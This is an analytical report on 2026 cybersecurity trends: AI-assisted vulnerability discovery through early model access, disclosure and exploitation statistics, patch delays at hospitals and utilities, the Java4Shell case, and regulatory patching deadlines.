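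Supporters of the hygiene view reply that separation and least privilege limit the damage from any flaw, known or not. If a broker service can read the full records of 25,000 customers, any serious flaw in it may expose all of them. Suppose instead that the database gives each broker's session access only to that broker's 50 clients. An attacker who takes over one session then gets 50 records, and would need 500 sessions to get all 25,000, with many more chances for somebody to notice. The database has to enforce this limit, because SQL injection can bypass checks that exist only on the website.

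The first South Korean breaches offer some support for this reply. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, says the damage was limited because the attacker reached only supporting networks and could take only some of the information. These networks were separate from the core systems and less secure. By comparison, a 2025 breach at the online retailer Coupang affected 33 million users. But Hwang also thinks the first breaches may have been a trial, with larger attacks to follow.

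Later incidents were more worrying. The thefts from smaller firms show that some attackers reached systems that could move money. At Korea Development Bank, staff found signs of abnormal access in the retirement pension and banking systems, according to *은행권 해킹 도미노···국책은행 산은도 고객정보 유출 가능성* (노, 2026). Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to use weakly secured systems to get into more sensitive ones, which separation is supposed to prevent.

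Separation also has to work as designed. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the mistake in the router's settings let the models bypass part of the separation. In one sense this supports Meyers, because a configuration error is an ordinary weakness. But specialists had built that network to resist attack, and a hospital with two or three IT staff will probably make such mistakes too. It would have to test its barriers regularly after installing them.

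For hospitals and utilities, network separation may still be the most useful of these controls, because it can protect equipment that nobody can patch. But South Korea's rules requiring financial firms to keep internal networks apart from outside ones also make it harder to use external AI services to look for flaws. Regulators there have been discussing an exception for security work since June, and the FSC's chairman said after the breaches that there was "no choice but to use AI" in defence. Banks would have to list, test and restrict every connection that such an exception allowed.

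## Did early access make software safer?

If the head-start argument is right, firms that received Mythos Preview early should have found and fixed more flaws than other firms, and attackers should have had fewer left to use. Researchers can test both predictions with public records. In the most detailed test so far, Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, analysed 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. The records name the company whose software had each flaw and, in most cases, the person or team that found it. CISA's catalogue of known attacks and a larger one from VulnCheck show whether anyone exploited it.

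### How the study works

Mosk estimated the effect of access using difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in disclosures at firms without access from the change over the same months at firms with it. Comparing the same firms before and after the launch of Project Glasswing would not be enough, because other AI models also improved in 2026 and disclosures might have risen anyway.

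The firms with access are Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic's terms barred them from its models, so none could join Glasswing later and distort the comparison. Mosk also added nine Russian firms, which the terms bar too, but they had published only ten flaws in the period and made almost no difference to the results. The second check uses 26 large firms outside China that were not members at launch, including Oracle, Intel and five US banks. Some of these may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the project in June, so that comparison stops at the end of May.

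The published averages show how the calculation works. The Chinese firms together published 157 flaws a month in the six months before the launch and 193 a month in the six months after it, or 1.23 times as many. The average firm with access went from 29 a month to 116, or 3.96 times as many. Dividing 3.96 by 1.23 gives about 3.2, so firms with access published roughly three times as many flaws as they would have if their disclosures had grown at the Chinese rate. But Microsoft and Google accounted for most of the rise among firms with access. Mosk's main estimate, which weights every firm equally, is 2.2 times.

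All this assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Nobody can observe that directly, but Mosk found no significant difference between the groups' trends before the launch partners received the model. Mosk also repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect.

### More flaws published and no slower repair

The main estimate is that disclosures rose by about 120%, or 36 extra per firm per month. The estimate stays between about 100% and 140% when any one of the 13 firms is left out, so no single company accounts for the result.

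High-impact disclosures rose by about 150%, or 23 per firm per month. Mosk counts a flaw as high-impact if its damage score is above the median for all CVEs, which is a looser test than a "high" severity rating. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as disclosures of the kind AI finds most easily, such as memory errors that make a program crash.

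The dates suggest that the firms were not simply publishing old reports they had held back. A software maker usually reserves a CVE number after accepting a report or confirming a flaw, and the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22. Disclosures that had waited more than three months did not increase.

Mosk measured repair speed in two ways. The first uses reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it told a company about a flaw and publishes an advisory once the company has released a fix. Firms with access did not become slower at fixing these flaws relative to other firms, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The second follows four organisations that package Linux and related software for users. Their median time to release a fix for a flaw in a Glasswing firm's software stayed at one day.

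Open-source maintainers who say that repair is the bottleneck could still be right despite these results, because most of the firms in Mosk's study can pay staff to fix flaws. The measures also leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or published yet. Glasswing partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. The gap is partly because the 10,000 came from about 50 partners, but Mosk accepts that some flaws may also remain undisclosed because there are too few people to fix them.

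### How much of the rise came from access

The 120% estimate compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that could not use any of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released to the public elsewhere in February. Mosk separately estimated that the release of Opus 4.6 raised disclosures by about 57% and that access to Mythos Preview raised them by a further 63%. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI also opened a programme for trusted partners on 7 May, and some of the same firms may have used it. The 120% therefore probably includes some benefit from American AI models in general.

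The 26 large firms outside China could use those public models, so they are a better comparison group for measuring what Mythos Preview added. Disclosures rose by about 40% relative to these firms, which is only marginally significant on the standard test. But this comparison covers just the first two months after the launch. The rise relative to Chinese firms was also modest in those months, so the shorter period may explain much of the difference between the two comparisons.

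Who found the extra flaws also complicates the result. The firms' own security teams went from about 4 published finds per firm per month to 32, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that the model helped. But reports from outsiders rose by more, from 18 to 54. Some outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing members, but reports by people with no stated employer also tripled. Independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview, so their extra finds cannot be a direct result of access to it.

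Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison in other ways. Before the launch, the average Chinese firm published less than one flaw a month, while the average firm with access published 29. If Mosk uses only the 27 best-known Chinese technology companies, the estimated increase falls from 120% to about 90%. Since 2021, China has also required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists.

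Disclosure rules that stay the same do not bias the result, because the method compares changes. A crackdown on disclosure in April 2026 would have biased it, because the Chinese totals would have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Mosk looked for signs of a crackdown and found that disclosure had instead increased, with Chinese companies publishing 62 flaws per month in their own products after the launch, up from 46. This check would miss any flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

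The choice of firms is harder to correct for. Anthropic picked mostly large technology companies, which had more code to search than most firms and could act on what they found. A small company that makes software for water utilities might gain much less from the same model.

### Where outside researchers went

Before Glasswing, large companies bought many of their vulnerability reports from outsiders through bug bounties. Once a company could search its own code with a better model, outsiders were less likely to find a flaw first. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and measured how much of each one's work that year was on the 13 firms' code.

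After the launch, researchers who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected, based on a comparison with researchers who had no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they had changed where they searched rather than stopped searching.

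The effect is small in absolute terms, because most researchers rarely report flaws. The 981 who had done more than half their 2024 work on these firms' code each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of the decline may have started before the launch. People who happen to work a lot on one company's software in a given year often do less of it later, and the monthly figures were already falling slowly in 2025.

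Reports to the 13 firms from outsiders with no credits in 2024 roughly quadrupled, so total outside reports rose even though some established researchers left. Mosk argues that the researchers who left spread part of Glasswing's benefit to software the model had not reached. That is plausible, but the study groups software only by whether its maker was in Glasswing, in China or elsewhere. It therefore doesn't show whether these researchers moved to medical devices, where their work might help hospitals a lot, or to website plugins, where it would do little for hospitals.

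### Fewer attacks, or a smaller share?

The study's most encouraging result is a relative fall in attacks on newly published flaws. Before the launch, attackers were known to have exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

A share can fall without anyone being safer, though. Suppose firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, which is 1.4%. Next year the firms publish 2,500 and attackers again exploit 14. The share is now 0.56%, so it has fallen by three fifths, but there have been just as many successful exploits. In general, if disclosures grow k times and the number exploited stays the same:

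Fall in the share = 1 − 1/k

The share falls by two thirds when k is 3. The published averages give a k of 3.2, which is close enough that the growth in disclosures could account for the whole fall.

To address this, Mosk counts exploited flaws as well as calculating the share. The count compares the firms with access to the 26 large firms outside China, because attackers exploited only eight Chinese flaws within three months of publication, too few for a reliable estimate. Both before and after the launch, the firms with access published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk concludes that the lower share "reflects dilution" by a larger total of published flaws.

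The estimate is also imprecise. Mosk's best estimate is that the number of exploited flaws fell by about a third relative to the other large firms, but the standard error gives a 95% range from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. The finding that the number "did not change" therefore means only that the study could not detect a change. Early access may have prevented many attacks, or attacks may have increased somewhat.

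The table gives the changes in the share. A zero-day here is a flaw that attackers were already exploiting when it became public.

| Share of the 13 firms' flaws | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large firms outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited within one month | 1.4%, down 0.9 points | 1.6%, down 0.6 points (not significant) |
| Exploited within three months | 1.7%, down 0.8 points (not significant) | 1.9%, down 1.2 points |
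| Zero-days | 1.2%, down 0.8 points | 1.4%, down 0.9 points |

The starting shares differ because the two comparisons cover different months. Only the fall in zero-days is significant in both. Mosk treats even the significant results as suggestive because they come from just 13 firms.

Dilution affects the zero-day result too, and more strongly. Many zero-days become public because somebody notices an attack. A flaw that a company finds by scanning its own code almost by definition didn't come to light that way, so more scanning lowers the zero-day share nearly automatically. A head start should also lower the share, by letting companies find flaws before attackers do. But if that were happening, the number of zero-days should fall as well, and Mosk found no significant change in it.

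It may be too early to see an effect. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The 13 firms together also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large improvement would be hard to detect in half a year. Mosk's abstract says that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". As far as anyone knows, this is true of the additional flaws, but attackers might never have found them.

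Attackers may not keep ignoring the added flaws, for two reasons. First, the flaws' scores on a system that predicts exploitation were no lower than those of earlier flaws, although early scores depend partly on general features such as the type of flaw. Second, the number of these firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers had more ready-made code but did not visibly use more of it, which Mosk thinks is what one would expect if they have limited capacity and choose the most profitable targets. AI agents that do more of the attackers' work would increase that capacity.

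### Other counts from 2026

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar pattern across all software. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, even though the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. This supports Mosk's reading, but the two analyses are not fully independent, because Garrity's comes from VulnCheck and Mosk uses VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws.

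Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws in those months. If AI mostly found flaws that attackers would never have noticed or wanted, the rate should have been lower. But 14 cases are too few to settle whether it did, since the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

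The number of flaws a vendor fixes can be far larger than the number attackers use. Microsoft's July release fixed 622 flaws, of which attackers had already exploited two, according to Ullrich, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Microsoft rated 62 of the flaws as critical, but neither of the exploited ones was among them.

News coverage sometimes confuses shares with numbers. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) describes a forecast in which the burden of urgent patches and the urgent share of all flaws both stay flat. That is impossible while the total is rising, because at a steady share, twice as many disclosures mean twice as many urgent patches. According to Epoch AI's monthly figures, the total passed 66,000 in September.

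Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) is less reassuring. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100%, presumably using a different comparison.

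Google's count is consistent with Mosk's, which covers only flaws that large firms published up to May. Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, rather than to a large number of new zero-days. It thinks attackers may be using AI to compare patches and turn published flaws into exploits. If so, companies could be finding flaws before attackers do, while their customers install the fixes too late.

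Epoch AI counted the serious flaws (high- and critical-severity CVEs) published by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Oracle, Samsung and Mozilla. In July, its *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) put the June total at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest month before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI (2026) later raised the June figure to 1,550 and put July at about 2,500. It also revised the pre-Mythos record from roughly 440 to 490, because organisations rescore old flaws. On the revised figures, June was just over three times that record and July about five times.

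These counts have no comparison group. At least eight of the 21 organisations belonged to Glasswing by the end of May, but six others are among Mosk's 26 large firms without access at the launch. Oracle, one of those six, published 28 flaws per month before the launch and more than 700 per month from June to September. It may have joined Glasswing in June or used other models. Epoch AI notes that part of the overall rise may come from greater interest in looking for flaws.

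Some analysts doubt that the rise is as widespread as such totals suggest. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* examined the 100 organisations that issue the most CVEs and found a measurable recent acceleration at only 24. It criticises others for adding up figures from selected issuers and declaring a spike. However, its analysis dates from mid-2026, and the total for all issuers has since grown by more than the choice of organisations can explain.

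That total rose only from 5,923 in March to 6,824 in May, when few organisations had Mythos Preview. It then rose every month to October and reached 17,223 in November, after Anthropic had expanded Glasswing and similar models had become public. Most of the year's growth therefore came when the effect of early access could no longer be separated from that of access in general.

### What the records cannot show about banks and hospitals

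There is good evidence that early access helped large software makers find and fix more flaws, but much less evidence about the organisations that run their software. In Mosk's data, neither JPMorganChase, the only bank among the 13 firms, nor any of the five banks in the comparison group had published flaws before or after the launch. A CVE normally describes a flaw in a product that other people use, so there is usually no public record when a bank fixes a flaw in its own payment system. The study therefore cannot show how many flaws, if any, JPMorganChase fixed with the model.

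Hospitals and utilities would benefit mainly through their suppliers' patches. Mosk's data end when the supplier or a Linux distributor releases a fix, so they do not show whether anyone installed it. They also show little about the makers of infusion pumps or water-plant controllers.

More disclosures may increase the danger for a while to organizations that are slow to install updates. Suppose a hospital installs updates every three months, so a fix waits six weeks on average. If one of its software suppliers publishes 36 more flaws a month than before, the hospital will have about 54 more publicly known, unpatched flaws at any given time. Anyone who reads the patches can now learn about these flaws, which were already there.

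## Do fixes reach critical systems before attackers do?

A patch protects a hospital only if the hospital installs it before an attacker uses the flaw. In 2026, attackers who use a newly published flaw often start within days, while organisations typically take weeks to install the fix. However, the figures for attackers and organisations cover different flaws, and attackers never use most published flaws.

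### How soon attacks begin

In its August threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) looked at attacks on flaws with published exploit code. From January to June, 88% of the attacks it observed came within 48 hours of the code's release.

The 88% figure doesn't show what share of flaws attackers use within two days. It leaves out flaws with no public exploit code, and the 48 hours start when the code appears, which may be weeks after the flaw became public. It also appears to count attacks, not flaws. Suppose ten flaws have public exploit code. One attracts 880 attacks in the first two days, and the other nine attract 120 attacks between them over the following months. Then 88% of the attacks come within 48 hours, although attackers use only one of the ten flaws that quickly.

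Some early activity is also fairly harmless. A Linux flaw became public on 29 April, and a researcher published exploit code for it the same day. CrowdStrike saw widespread use of the code the next day, but about 94% of the events in the first 24 hours came from people testing it. However, CrowdStrike also found a group linked to Belarus exploiting the flaw just over 20 hours after publication.

Other security firms measure from the date a flaw is published. According to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026), the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 days in 2025. Fortinet found that attacks now begin 24 to 48 hours after disclosure, down from about a week, according to Expert Insights' *Patch Window Collapses As Attackers Exploit New Vulnerabilities In Under 48 Hours* (2026).

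Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites a steeper drop estimated by the security firm Checkmarx, from a median of 840 days between disclosure and exploitation in 2018 to under two days now. Comparisons like this can exaggerate the trend, because a flaw disclosed this year cannot yet have gone 840 days before its first attack.

All these firms sell protection against fast attacks, but their figures show the same trend. AI is not the only cause, since CrowdStrike notes that attackers were already speeding up before the most capable AI models appeared. It expects those models to shorten the time further.

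These fast attacks involve few flaws. Rapid7 confirmed exploitation of 146 newly published serious flaws in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024 but still only 0.8% of disclosures. An organisation therefore needs to install only a few patches within two days, but it often has to do so before anyone knows which flaws attackers will exploit. The number of flaws with a high predicted chance of exploitation but no confirmed attack fell from 338 in 2024 to 65 in 2025. Rapid7 concludes that attacks now follow publication too closely for such predictions to give much warning.

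### How long organisations take to patch

Verizon's annual study of data breaches gives the best recent figures on patching. Heaton reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43 in the 2026 edition. According to Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. If the median covers only flaws that organisations fixed, the typical wait is longer than 43 days. Verizon also found that about 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making this the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years.

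These figures combine all sectors, so they do not show how much slower a hospital or water utility is than a bank. Hospitals and utilities probably take longer than the median because they have fewer security staff and more equipment that they cannot alter themselves.

A rough calculation shows how much faster patching would help. Suppose organisations patch the same fraction of the remaining vulnerable machines each day, and half the machines are still unpatched after M days. After t days, the share still unpatched is:

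Share unpatched = 0.5^(t ÷ M)

If M is 43 days, 97% of the machines are still vulnerable after two days. Halving M to 21.5 days lowers that to 94%, so patching everything twice as fast would do little against attacks that arrive within two days. It would do more against later attacks, because the average machine would stay vulnerable for 31 days instead of 62. To protect half the machines within two days, M has to be 2 days, which few organisations could manage for more than a handful of urgent patches.

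### Java4Shell

A flaw in Java, published in November 2026, shows why even an urgent patch can take a long time to arrive. Programs written in Java need a runtime, the software that runs them, and many products come with their own copy. Quang Luong, a researcher at the security firm Calif, found a memory error in OpenJDK, the most popular runtime. According to Calif's *Java4Shell* (2026), Luong found the flaw in an hour and developed the first working exploit in two more, and the AI model cost less than $200.

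The $200 does not include Luong's time or expertise. Calif says its researchers supplied the context, and they first had to work out strategies for the AI agents to follow. The agents built most of the later exploits almost on their own. The case is good evidence that AI makes an expert much faster, but it does not show that a beginner could do the same for $200.

Calif's exploits took control of several widely used products in their default settings without a password. One was Keycloak, a login system that controls access to other programs. John Walsh of the software company IGEL Technology warns in *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* (Silverman, 2026) that a successful attack could disrupt a bank's transactions or interfere with a hospital's clinical systems.

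The table combines dates from CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026), GreyNoise's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938) Activity 2026* (2026) and Kovacs's *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (2026). CrowdSec and GreyNoise are security firms that monitor attacks across the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | A user publicly reports unexplained Java crashes, which this flaw had caused |
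| 8 September | Another developer traces the cause |
| 24 October | Calif reports the flaw to Oracle, the company behind Java |
| 17 November, 21:00 UTC | Oracle and OpenJDK release the fix |
| 17 November, 21:13 UTC | Calif publishes the details |
| 17 November, evening in the US | CISA calls for immediate patching |
| 19 November | Security firms report attempted attacks, while Cisco, Red Hat and others are still working on fixes for their products |
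| 27 November | CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws still does not list Java4Shell |
| 30 November | CrowdSec reports no mass exploitation |

Oracle took 24 days to fix the flaw after Calif's report, far less than the usual 90. But the fix came 161 days after the first public sign of the problem, crashes that could have led anyone who investigated them to the flaw. Users then had 13 minutes to install the patch before the details became public. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* that Calif did hold back its exploits for particular products "until everyone has had a chance to upgrade". The code published by Calif and others crashes Java but does not take over the machine.

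Researchers cautioned that taking over a machine would not be easy, according to Geller (2026), in *Critical Java vulnerability could help hackers compromise many popular applications*. An attacker has to adapt the method to each application, so GreyNoise thought mass exploitation might be difficult unless somebody released exploits for widely used products. In *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention*, Otto (2026) quotes Gal Elbaz of the security firm Oligo Security, who agreed that attackers would have to allow for differences in hardware, settings and applications, but thought "the technical barriers are clearly surmountable" because Calif had needed only a few hours.

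There is little sign so far of successful attacks. By 19 November, firms including GreyNoise and Cloudflare had seen probing and attempted exploits, but nobody had confirmed a break-in. On 24 November, CrowdSec made its detection rule more precise. Over the next five days, more than 16,000 installations of its software together reported a single matching request, from a Microsoft address that CrowdSec considers safe. CrowdSec's public tracker showed 20 to 35 addresses a day over the same period, so wider counts of attempts may include a lot of harmless traffic.

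Java4Shell has therefore not followed the pattern in CrowdStrike's 88% figure, probably because the exploits attackers most want are still private. But two weeks is a short time, and sensors that look for mass scanning could easily miss a careful attack on one bank. If AI agents can adapt the exploit to each product as readily as Calif found, the need to adapt it may delay attackers more than it deters them.

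### From Oracle's patch to a hospital's machines

The day after the fix, US hospitals were searching their networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs for the flaw, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026). John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, said the aim was to "patch before they hack".

Finding every copy of Java is difficult. A hospital knows about the Java it installed itself, but other copies are inside the records systems, network equipment and other products it bought. CISA warned that these copies may not appear separately in an organisation's list of software. A scanner that reads only the list of installed programs could miss them.

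The hospital then has to work out which copies are vulnerable. The flaw mainly affects Java 17 and later on recent Intel and AMD servers. Standard versions of Java 8 and 11 do not have it, so some of the hospital's oldest programs are safe from this flaw, though they may well have others. Oracle's November update also fixed 651 other flaws across its products, and the hospital's staff have to decide which of those fixes can wait.

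A hospital can install a corrected version of Java straight away where it manages the copy itself, but it usually has to wait for the supplier when the copy is inside another company's product. If the hospital replaced that copy on its own, the product could stop working or the hospital could lose its technical support. CrowdSec notes that Java4Shell is harder to fix than a flaw in a library because it is in the runtime, where there is no single file to replace. Even Cisco and Red Hat, which have far more programmers than a typical supplier of hospital software, were still working on fixes two days after Oracle's patch. On 18 November it was still unclear whether the health records systems made by Cerner, which Oracle owns, had the flaw.

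The hospital has to test the supplier's fix, because a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the security company Surfshark, told Reuters that "patching that much, that quickly, makes systems less stable". That same week, the US director of national intelligence blamed a software patch for disrupting the National Security Agency's internal network, The Record reported.

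Finally, somebody has to restart the system. For a records system, the hospital has to choose a time when wards can manage on paper. Suppose a supplier takes 14 days to release its fix, the hospital tests it for five days, and the next maintenance slot is a week later. The hospital is then protected on day 26. If it halves its testing time, it saves two or three days at most, and none if it still has to wait for the same slot. A faster supplier would help more, but the hospital has little control over how quickly the supplier releases a fix.

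As of 18 November, the American Hospital Association knew of no harm to hospital operations other than the work of responding. Nobody had said how many hospitals had finished patching.

### Why medical and industrial equipment waits for months

Infusion pumps and industrial controllers run embedded software, which is built into a device to do a particular job. As with wolfSSL, a fix to a shared component has to go through each device's maker, which must also check that every model still doses a drug or opens a valve correctly. A hospital or utility can begin its own tests only after the maker has finished.

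Installation can be slow too. If a technician has to update a hospital's 400 infusion pumps by hand, at ten a day, the work takes eight weeks, even if staff can always spare ten pumps. Updates at a power station may have to wait for a planned outage, and these may be a year apart. Some devices cannot be updated at all.

AI may greatly increase the number of known flaws in this equipment. In November 2026 the security firm Forescout examined ten popular TCP/IP stacks, the programs that let devices communicate over a network. It used an AI harness, which is software that directs a model and gives it tools. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports that the harness helped researchers find 99 flaws in 90 hours, work they estimated would have taken nine months without AI.

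The nine months are an estimate, not a comparison with a human team, and a count of flaws does not show how many would let an attacker control a device. The flaws are still worrying because many manufacturers may use the same stack, and the owner of a pump or a controller seldom knows which stack the device contains. Forescout's researchers can search ten stacks in under four days of running time, and criminals with a similar harness could search the same code. Each manufacturer that uses an affected stack may need months to deliver a fix.

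### Protecting what nobody can patch yet

Until a fix is in place, operators can reduce the risk with other safeguards. For Java4Shell, CISA suggested filtering and limiting the data that programs accept, restricting what people can reach without logging in, and watching for unexpected crashes or suspicious Java activity. Operators can also switch off the faulty feature, which exists only to make Java faster, until they have a corrected version.

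Such measures can spread much faster than patches. CrowdSec released its first detection rule 14 hours after the fix, and 15,041 installations had it by 23 November. Many hospital suppliers would still have been testing their patches at that point.

But the people who write a filter have to guess what attacks will look like, and CrowdSec had to refine its rule after six days. A filter on incoming requests also doesn't help if the vulnerable program makes the connection itself. Another researcher showed Calif that an attacker could compromise a Java program when it connects to a hostile server. Switching off the faulty feature is more reliable, but a hospital may not be able to change the settings inside a supplier's product.

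Isolating a machine can protect it even when nobody recognises the attack. A hospital could set its firewall to let infusion pumps exchange data only with the server that manages them. An attacker who has taken over an office computer then cannot reach the pumps directly. But the pumps still need the server, so an attacker who takes it over through a flaw such as Java4Shell can reach every pump. The hospital therefore has to patch the server quickly, even if the pumps go unpatched for months.

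Isolation can also fail because of ordinary changes. A manufacturer may need remote access to repair a scanner, or an employee may open a connection during an emergency and forget to close it. Someone has to keep checking for such gaps, and a small utility may not have the staff to do it.

### Free help for operators with few staff

In September 2026, Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, launched Scan for Good, a free service for such operators. It uses AI to look for weaknesses in the internet-facing systems of critical infrastructure, public services and charities. Wiz's researchers confirm each finding and help the organisation fix it. All infrastructure operators can apply, according to *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads, hospitals* (Geller, 2026).

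By the launch, organisations had fixed hundreds of weaknesses that the programme found, according to Luttwak and Nagli (2026), in *Scan for Good*. They describe five cases involving public-interest organisations:

| Organisation | What the AI found |
|---|---|
| Public hospital | Anyone online could control a mobile alert channel for the whole hospital and see staff contact details |
| Private hospital | A flaw in the appointment-booking site gave control of a server and exposed patients' clinical information |
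| Local authority | A public service exposed personal, health and financial data on about 5,000 elderly residents |
| Public rail operator | A leaked database allowed control of routes, schedules and service announcements |
| National archive | An exposed key allowed anyone to read, change or delete 8.8 million files |

Most of these weaknesses came from exposed keys or missing access checks rather than uninstalled patches, so the owner could fix many of them without waiting for a supplier or buying new equipment. This supports the view of CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers that neglected systems are a large part of the problem. It also suggests that a small organisation can quickly remove some serious risks once someone points them out.

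Luttwak and Nagli do not say how many organisations Wiz scanned or how many weaknesses remain unfixed, so the programme's success rate is unknown. The programme examines only internet-facing systems that Wiz is authorised to examine. It might find a water utility's exposed remote-access page, but it would not detect an old controller behind it or install the controller's updates.

Other free services are older. CISA scans water utilities' internet-facing systems for known flaws if they ask. Since 2024, Microsoft has offered free security assessments and training to rural hospitals in the US, and a project from the hacker conference DEF CON has matched volunteers with small water utilities. The volunteers address the staff shortage most directly, because a utility's only computer specialist may work part-time and have no time to act on a scan's results. But volunteers cannot be on duty every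 night, and there are far more small utilities than any volunteer project has reached.

### Legal and regulatory deadlines

The clearest change in 2026 was CISA's June directive to US federal civilian agencies, which combined two earlier directives and shortened the deadline for the most urgent flaws. CISA previously set a separate deadline for each exploited flaw, usually 14 to 21 days, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026). Agencies now have three days, including weekends, to address the most urgent flaws by patching them, disabling the affected software or taking the system off the internet. Less urgent flaws have deadlines of 14 or 60 days, or can wait for the next upgrade.

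Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA gave AI as one of its reasons for the directive, citing both the number of flaws people now find and how quickly attackers use them. The directive therefore asks agencies to fix a few flaws faster and allows them to postpone others. This is sensible given Rapid7's finding that attackers use fewer than 1% of published flaws.

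Its weakness is that one of the main signs of urgency is a listing in CISA's catalogue, which CISA adds only after attackers have started using the flaw. A listing can come months after the first attacks. Attackers had exploited a flaw in Oracle's web server software since January 2026, the month Oracle released the patch, but CISA added it only on 24 August and gave agencies until 27 August to fix it, according to SecurityWeek. Java4Shell was not in the catalogue ten days after its publication, so its formal deadline was probably longer than three days, even though CISA had called for immediate patching.

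Deadlines elsewhere vary a good deal:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's June 2026 directive | US federal civilian agencies | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next upgrade, depending on risk |
| Cyber Essentials | UK organisations that want the certificate | 14 days for high-risk and critical updates |
| Reliability standard CIP-007 | Many power grid operators in North America | 35 days to assess a new patch, then 35 days to install it or plan other protection |

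The grid standard allows for equipment that engineers cannot restart at short notice. An operator can take up to 70 days and still comply, and can then use a compensating control instead of the patch. This pace is realistic for a substation, but much too slow if attackers can reach the vulnerable machine from the internet.

CISA's directive does not bind hospitals, banks or utilities, but it may affect them indirectly. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. A cloud company that patches faster for the government may do so for its other customers too. Agencies must also review their contracts with the suppliers that run their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

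Insurers may apply the most direct pressure. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, suggests that they could adopt the three-day limit as a benchmark, although it does not bind them. A hospital could then face higher premiums or a disputed claim for missing a deadline that its supplier made impossible to meet. An insurer could avoid this by letting the hospital disconnect a system that it cannot patch in time, as CISA lets federal agencies do. But a hospital can disconnect an appointment-booking site far more easily than the records system its doctors are using.

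## Do security products detect AI-driven attacks?

A hospital that has to wait weeks for a supplier's patch depends on detecting and stopping intruders in the meantime. Security products often detect signs of an AI agent's attack. But in the best-documented cases of 2026, the warnings were incomplete, or the agents were active for days before defenders stopped them.

### Known patterns and unusual behaviour

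Security products detect attacks in two main ways. Signature detection compares files and network traffic with a list of known threats, such as a particular malicious program or the kind of request that exploits a certain flaw. Behavioural detection monitors what programs and users do and raises an alert when, for example, a web server starts searching for passwords or an employee's account copies thousands of records at three in the morning.

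An exploit for an unknown flaw gets past signature detection because nobody has written a signature for it. Behavioural detection can still flag what the intruder does next, since collecting passwords or copying data looks much the same whichever flaw they used to get in.

Behavioural detection fails when hostile actions look ordinary. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the administrators' own tools may do nothing that seems unusual. Some exploits also achieve the attacker's goal in a single step. If a flaw in a website exposes its customers' records, the attacker can take them without running a program on the server.

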